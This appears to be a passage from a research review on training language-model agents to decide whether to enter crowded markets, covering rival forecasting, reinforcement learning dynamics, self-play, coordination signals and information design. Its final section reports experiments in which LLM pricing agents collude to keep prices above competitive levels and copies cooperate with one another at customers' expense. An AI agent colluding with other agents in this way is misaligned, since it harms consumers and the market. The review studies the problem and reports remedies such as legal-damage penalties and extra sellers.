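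Accurate information about the opponent helped more reliably. In 54 recorded situations, GPT-5.4 chose the best action 66.7% of the time when it used its own estimate of what the opponent expected it to do, and 96.3% when the researchers supplied the true figure. In a separate test, its estimates were less accurate than always guessing 50%. An agent deciding whether to enter should therefore use a reliable count of entrants if one exists, and rely on its own forecast only when there isn't one.

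*SOM* (2026) offers a more structured way to forecast what a rival will do. The agent first builds an explicit model of which observable factors influence the rival's decision, then uses that model to predict the decision. For market entry, those factors might include the rival's costs and what it has read about the market.

In theory, predicting rivals' next moves is enough if the agent gets many tries. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) shows that agents that learn to make these predictions and respond well to them eventually come close to an equilibrium of the one-round game. The proof excludes some games but not the market-entry game, where a player can always secure v by staying out. However, an agent may get only one try at entering a market.

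A second instruction tells agents to ask who else received the same information. Suppose 100 agents read a report about a market with room for 20. An agent that expects 10 rivals will enter, but it may stay out once it realises that the other 99 have read the report too. As with the warned drivers in the traffic game, this doesn't help if all the agents react in the same way. In the symmetric equilibrium, each agent enters with probability 19/99, or about 19%. To do this, each agent needs a private random number and has to base its decision on it.

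### What the entry game rewards

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The model makes many decisions, and training makes the choices that earned more reward more likely. What the model learns in the market-entry game depends on how its rivals behave during training.

If each of the other N − 1 players enters with probability p, the average number of entrants, including the agent, is 1 + (N − 1)p. Substituting this for m in the payoff v + h(c − m) and subtracting the v from staying out gives the average gain from entering:

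h(c − 1 − (N − 1)p)

With twelve players and a capacity of six, this is h(5 − 11p). The table shows what an agent would learn from different rivals, and what would happen if twelve copies of the trained agent then played each other.

| Rivals in training | Average gain from entering | What the agent learns | When twelve copies meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay out | +5h | Always enter | Each loses 6h |
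| Enter 30% of the time | +1.7h | Always enter | Each loses 6h |
| Enter 60% of the time | −1.6h | Never enter | The market is empty |
| Copies that are also learning | Moves towards zero | Enter about 45% of the time | They break even on average |

An agent trained against rivals that enter with any fixed probability other than exactly 5/11 learns to do the same thing every time. Against the first two kinds of rival, training would itself produce an agent that behaves as if it had no competitors, because entering was always profitable.

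Copies that learn at the same time correct one another. When p is below 5/11, entering pays, so all the copies enter more often and the gain shrinks. When p is above 5/11, entering loses and they enter less often. In a simple version of this process, each update changes p to

p + a(5 − 11p)

where a is the size of the learning step. If p starts at 0.9 and a is 0.02, p falls to 0.80, then 0.73, and reaches 0.49 after ten updates. If a is above 2/11, each correction overshoots by more than the last, and the copies swing between crowding the market and leaving it empty.

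Agents that learn separately may instead settle into fixed roles, as in the analysis by Duffy and Hopkins. Mori and Johnson cite a similar prediction by Whitehead for reinforcement learners in the El Farol bar game. Copies that share one set of weights can't do this unless something in their input distinguishes them.

Randomness also affects how well separate learners coordinate. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes a bar-game study in which simple learning programs coordinated best with moderate random exploration. They got stuck in partly coordinated patterns when they explored too little, and did worse than if they had flipped coins when they explored too much.

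### What can break the training

An agent that has learned the right probability can still behave wrongly if the product using it always picks the most likely output. An agent with a 45% chance of entering would then never enter. With a capacity of eight, the equilibrium probability is 64%, so the same rule makes all twelve copies enter and each loses 4h. Always picking the most likely output can also prevent learning, because an agent that always makes the same choice never observes the payoff from the other. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) reports that agents relying on prompts alone struggle to reach stable outcomes when the equilibrium requires randomising. Its solution separates the model's reasoning from the process that updates the agent's choices.

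Training with a fixed number of players causes a different failure. Suppose an agent always trains with 11 rivals and learns to enter 45% of the time, regardless of the number in its prompt. In a market with 24 such agents and the same capacity of six, the equilibrium probability of entry is only 22%, but about 11 agents enter on average, and an agent that enters loses about 5.5h on average. Varying the number of rivals doesn't help if the agent can't see it. An agent that meets 11 rivals half the time and 23 the other half will learn to enter 29% of the time, too rarely for the smaller market and too often for the larger one. Training should therefore vary both N and c and give the agent either their values or evidence from which to estimate them.

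The rivals an agent trains against may also differ from those it meets in use. The scores below (out of 50), also from Xie and colleagues, are for a hide-and-seek model after reinforcement learning.

| Opponent | Score as seeker | Score as hider |
|---|---|---|
| A program that repeats winning moves and changes losing ones | +38.3 | +33.4 |
| A program that models how its opponent learns | +1.0 | +0.5 |
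| GPT-5.4 | −8.6 | −17.5 |

The researchers had no matching scores from before training, so we can't tell how much the training added. But the trained model could exploit a simple rule and still lose badly to another language model.

In contests of skill, the rivals used in training must also decide for themselves whether to enter. Training against randomly assigned opponents would teach agents reference-group neglect, because those opponents tend to be weaker than ones who enter expecting to do well.

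### Self-play and varied opponents

Self-play, in which a model trains by playing against itself, can teach skills that carry over to new games. In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on tic-tac-toe, a very simple poker game and a small version of the cooperative card game Hanabi. Their method gives credit to individual turns and compares each player's results only with those of others in the same role, since moving first may be an advantage. The model's results also improved in harder games it had not trained on, by 28.7% in Leduc Hold'em, a larger poker game, and by 22.9% in a harder version of Hanabi. Groups of agents using the model did better on mathematics and science questions too, by 3.5% on average.

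Poker is the closest of these games to market entry. A player can fold instead of matching a bet, and a good player considers that opponents who bet tend to hold strong cards, just as an entrant should consider that rivals who enter tend to be skilled. But all six games had only two players, so the model never had to estimate how many rivals it would face.

*SPIRAL* (2025) also reports that self-play in two-player zero-sum games improved performance in unfamiliar games and raised scores on academic reasoning tests by up to 10%. *Stratagem* (2026) argues that such training, which rewards only the final win or loss, tends to teach game-specific tricks. It proposes giving extra credit for reasoning that could apply elsewhere, such as listing the possible cases and calculating the expected value of each.

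Training seems to work less well when players need to make different choices from each other. In *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs*, further training moved models much closer to equilibrium in several games, and in games that reward players for making the same choice, the models settled on one. But in Chicken, even trained models had difficulty reaching an outcome where only one player gives way. Chicken resembles a market with room for only one of two firms, so the result is discouraging for entry decisions.

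Training against more varied opponents may help an agent handle rivals it has never met. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes several methods. One trains an agent against mixtures of strategies, and another trains it with partners at different stages of learning. A third discourages arbitrary conventions, such as always leaving the first option to the other player. These conventions work between partners who trained together but fail with strangers.

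Training against varied opponents can teach agents to adapt to their rivals. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small sequence models, which are much simpler than language models, on 100-round games of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple programs with randomly chosen rules. The agents weren't told which kind of opponent they faced. In a separate test, agents trained only against the random programs learned to work out an opponent's rule during a game and adapt to it. When the researchers removed the varied opponents or revealed who each opponent was, the agents ended up betraying each other.

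Leaving out information during training similarly improved forecasts. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to predict the moves of programs in recorded games. One version's training examples always included a description of the opponent, while only half of another version's did. When neither had a description, the second version's error was 32% lower. It was better at predicting the more sophisticated programs but worse at predicting the simplest one. The researchers didn't test whether better forecasts improved live play.

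### Changing the market instead of the agent

A market's organiser can also make the decision easier by assigning turns, so that each agent sees how many others have entered before it chooses. In the twelve-player game, an agent enters if fewer than five others have done so. The sixth entrant earns the same as it would by staying out, and once six have entered, the rest stay out. Agents don't need to forecast their rivals' choices, provided that later agents follow the same rule. Rotating the order gives everyone the same chance over time.

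A published count works this well only if it is current. Agents that see last round's count can all move to the same place, as 16 copies of GPT-6 Luna did when they kept moving together between two servers.

If all agents have to choose at once, the organiser can send each a different instruction. *Scalable Coordination with Chance-Constrained Correlated Equilibria via Reduced-Rank Structure* (2026) gives the example of two drivers at an intersection. A driver gains 1 by going while the other stops, loses 1 by stopping, and loses 5 in a collision. A random signal assigns one driver to go and the other to stop. The driver assigned to go would do worse by 2 if they stopped, and the driver assigned to stop would do worse by 4 if they went, so both obey. On average, they break even. Without the signal, each driver would go a third of the time in the symmetric equilibrium and lose 1 on average.

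The entry game can use the same kind of signal. The organiser draws five of the twelve agents at random and tells only those five to enter. Each entrant gains h, and an agent told to stay out would gain nothing by entering as the sixth. Economists call this kind of arrangement a correlated equilibrium. On average, each agent earns 0.42h more per round than in the symmetric equilibrium. Drawing only three agents would earn the group more, but an agent told to stay out could then gain 2h by entering as the fourth.

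The signal also has to reach nearly every agent. If four of the twelve don't receive it and always enter, the five chosen agents bring the total to nine and every entrant loses 3h. No published experiment appears to have tested such a signal on language models in an entry game, but the leader and follower labels helped two copies choose different targets, which is encouraging.

None of this brings entry down to the social optimum. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives an example in which independent learners sharing a resource end up with costs a third higher than necessary. Better training doesn't help, because each learner is already doing what is best for itself. The paper suggests central planning or a charge for use. In the twelve-player game, an entry fee of 2.5h would lower the equilibrium probability of entry from 5/11 to 5/22, the probability at which independent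 entrants gain the most as a group. But the fee would take the whole gain of 6.8h, so the players would benefit only if the organiser returned the money.

### Guiding workers to contests

*Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* applies the idea of assigned turns to platforms where people compete to design a logo or write a program. Its algorithm puts workers in order, then recommends the best contest for each one given the recommendations already made. For a simple version where each worker joins one contest and values all contests equally, the paper proves that no worker would gain by switching.

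When workers vary more, their order matters and is hard to choose by hand. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o mini write and revise code for ranking workers, keeping the versions that produced high total effort and low regret. A worker's regret is how much more they could have earned in another contest. The search used 50 simulated cases with ten workers and three contests each, and the resulting code also worked on cases with up to 60 workers.

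In one of the harder settings, with 60 workers and three contests, the version chosen for low regret produced a total effort of 72.3, compared with 67.4 for a standard method that repeatedly lets workers switch to their best contest. The largest regret of any worker was also about half as high under the low-regret version, at 0.72 compared with 1.40. The standard method did better in the simplest setting, where it left no regret.

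The workers in these tests were simulated, and the language model only wrote the ranking code. Every worker had to enter at least one contest, so the study concerns which contest to enter, not whether to enter. Its measure of success favours the platform, which benefits from total effort, although effort is a burden to the contestants.

### What agents see of one another

Showing agents more about their rivals can lower the group's score. In the bar game run by Ilami and Heydari, ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B chose whether to go to a bar or stay home. Going scored 10 if at most six agents went and −2 otherwise, while staying home scored 1. Every agent saw the previous round's total attendance, and the researchers varied which agents could also see the past choices of particular others. The group's score over 20 rounds, with later rounds counting slightly less, was 192 when agents saw nobody's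 individual choices and 125 when they saw everyone's.

Both scores are low compared with the roughly 821 points the group would have scored if exactly six agents had gone every round. In the symmetric equilibrium, the group would score about 128, because going would earn no more on average than the 1 point for staying home. The agents that saw everyone therefore scored about as well as independent, self-interested players would have.

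The agents tended to move away from the choices of those they observed. When many agents avoid the same crowd at once, they can leave the bar empty and then overfill it. In games where agents gain by making the same choice, seeing more of the others usually helped or did no harm. Results in the bar game also depended on which agents were linked, and were worst when the agents were split into two groups with little contact between them. All these results come from one small model.

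How the information is presented also matters. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025), agents repeatedly chose routes through a network. Those that saw a summary of past rounds moved steadily towards equilibrium, while in one of the two games, those that saw the full conversation history mostly didn't. Telling agents how much better they could have done on another route also helped. A platform could similarly tell each agent what entering or staying out would have earned it last time.

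### The risk of collusion

The main objection to this training is that an agent that predicts its rivals well may also find it easier to collude with them. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes an experiment by Fish and colleagues that gives some support for this. GPT-4 agents set prices and kept notes. When the researchers replaced an agent's notes with text about avoiding a price war, it set significantly higher prices, so thinking about how rivals would react made it compete less.

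The varied training by Weis and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Their agents learned to adapt to opponents, then to exploit opponents that adapt, and finally to cooperate. Cooperation between competing firms can mean high prices, though it is welcome in many other settings.

Copies may cooperate even without a shared history. Kundu and colleagues found that most of the models they tested cooperated when told that their partner was exactly like them. Copies that reasoned this way about entry would enter with probability 5/22, half the equilibrium rate, which is good for the copies but probably bad for their customers. A trainer could cause this by accident by rewarding copies for their combined profit instead of their own, which also pushes their probability of entry towards 5/22.

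Collusion seems to need conditions that crowded markets often lack. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents based on DeepSeek-R1 set prices repeatedly. They prompted some agents to care about long-run profit and others to care only about the current round.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two that care about the long run | 22% |
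| Two that care only about the current round | about 0% |
| One of each | 10% |
| Two, one with less data about its rival's prices | 7% |
| Three that care about the long run | 36% |
| Four that care about the long run | 11% |
| Five that care about the long run | 3% |

Pairing a larger language model with a smaller one didn't lower prices, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. Prices stayed 21% above the competitive level. Pairing a language model with a simpler learning program brought prices down to between 2% and 8% above that level.

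These results suggest that a trainer can teach agents to forecast entry without teaching them to collude. In one-round games with changing opponents, agents have no later round in which to reward restraint or punish a rival, so an agent rewarded for its own profit has little reason to hold back. Kang similarly predicts that agents that look only one move ahead will generally fail to sustain cooperation that depends on future rewards. But this training would give agents less practice at learning about the same rivals over time, practice that Weis and colleagues provided by using varied opponents.

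Warnings alone are a weak safeguard against collusion. Garra tested three remedies on pairs of DeepSeek-V3.1 agents, which often priced above the competitive level when their prompt stressed long-run profit. A warning in the prompt lowered prices but didn't eliminate the overpricing. Deducting expected legal damages from the agents' profits brought prices close to the competitive level, and adding another active seller lowered them most. High prices should attract new entrants, so agents that judge entry well could also make collusion harder to sustain, as long as they don't join it after entering.
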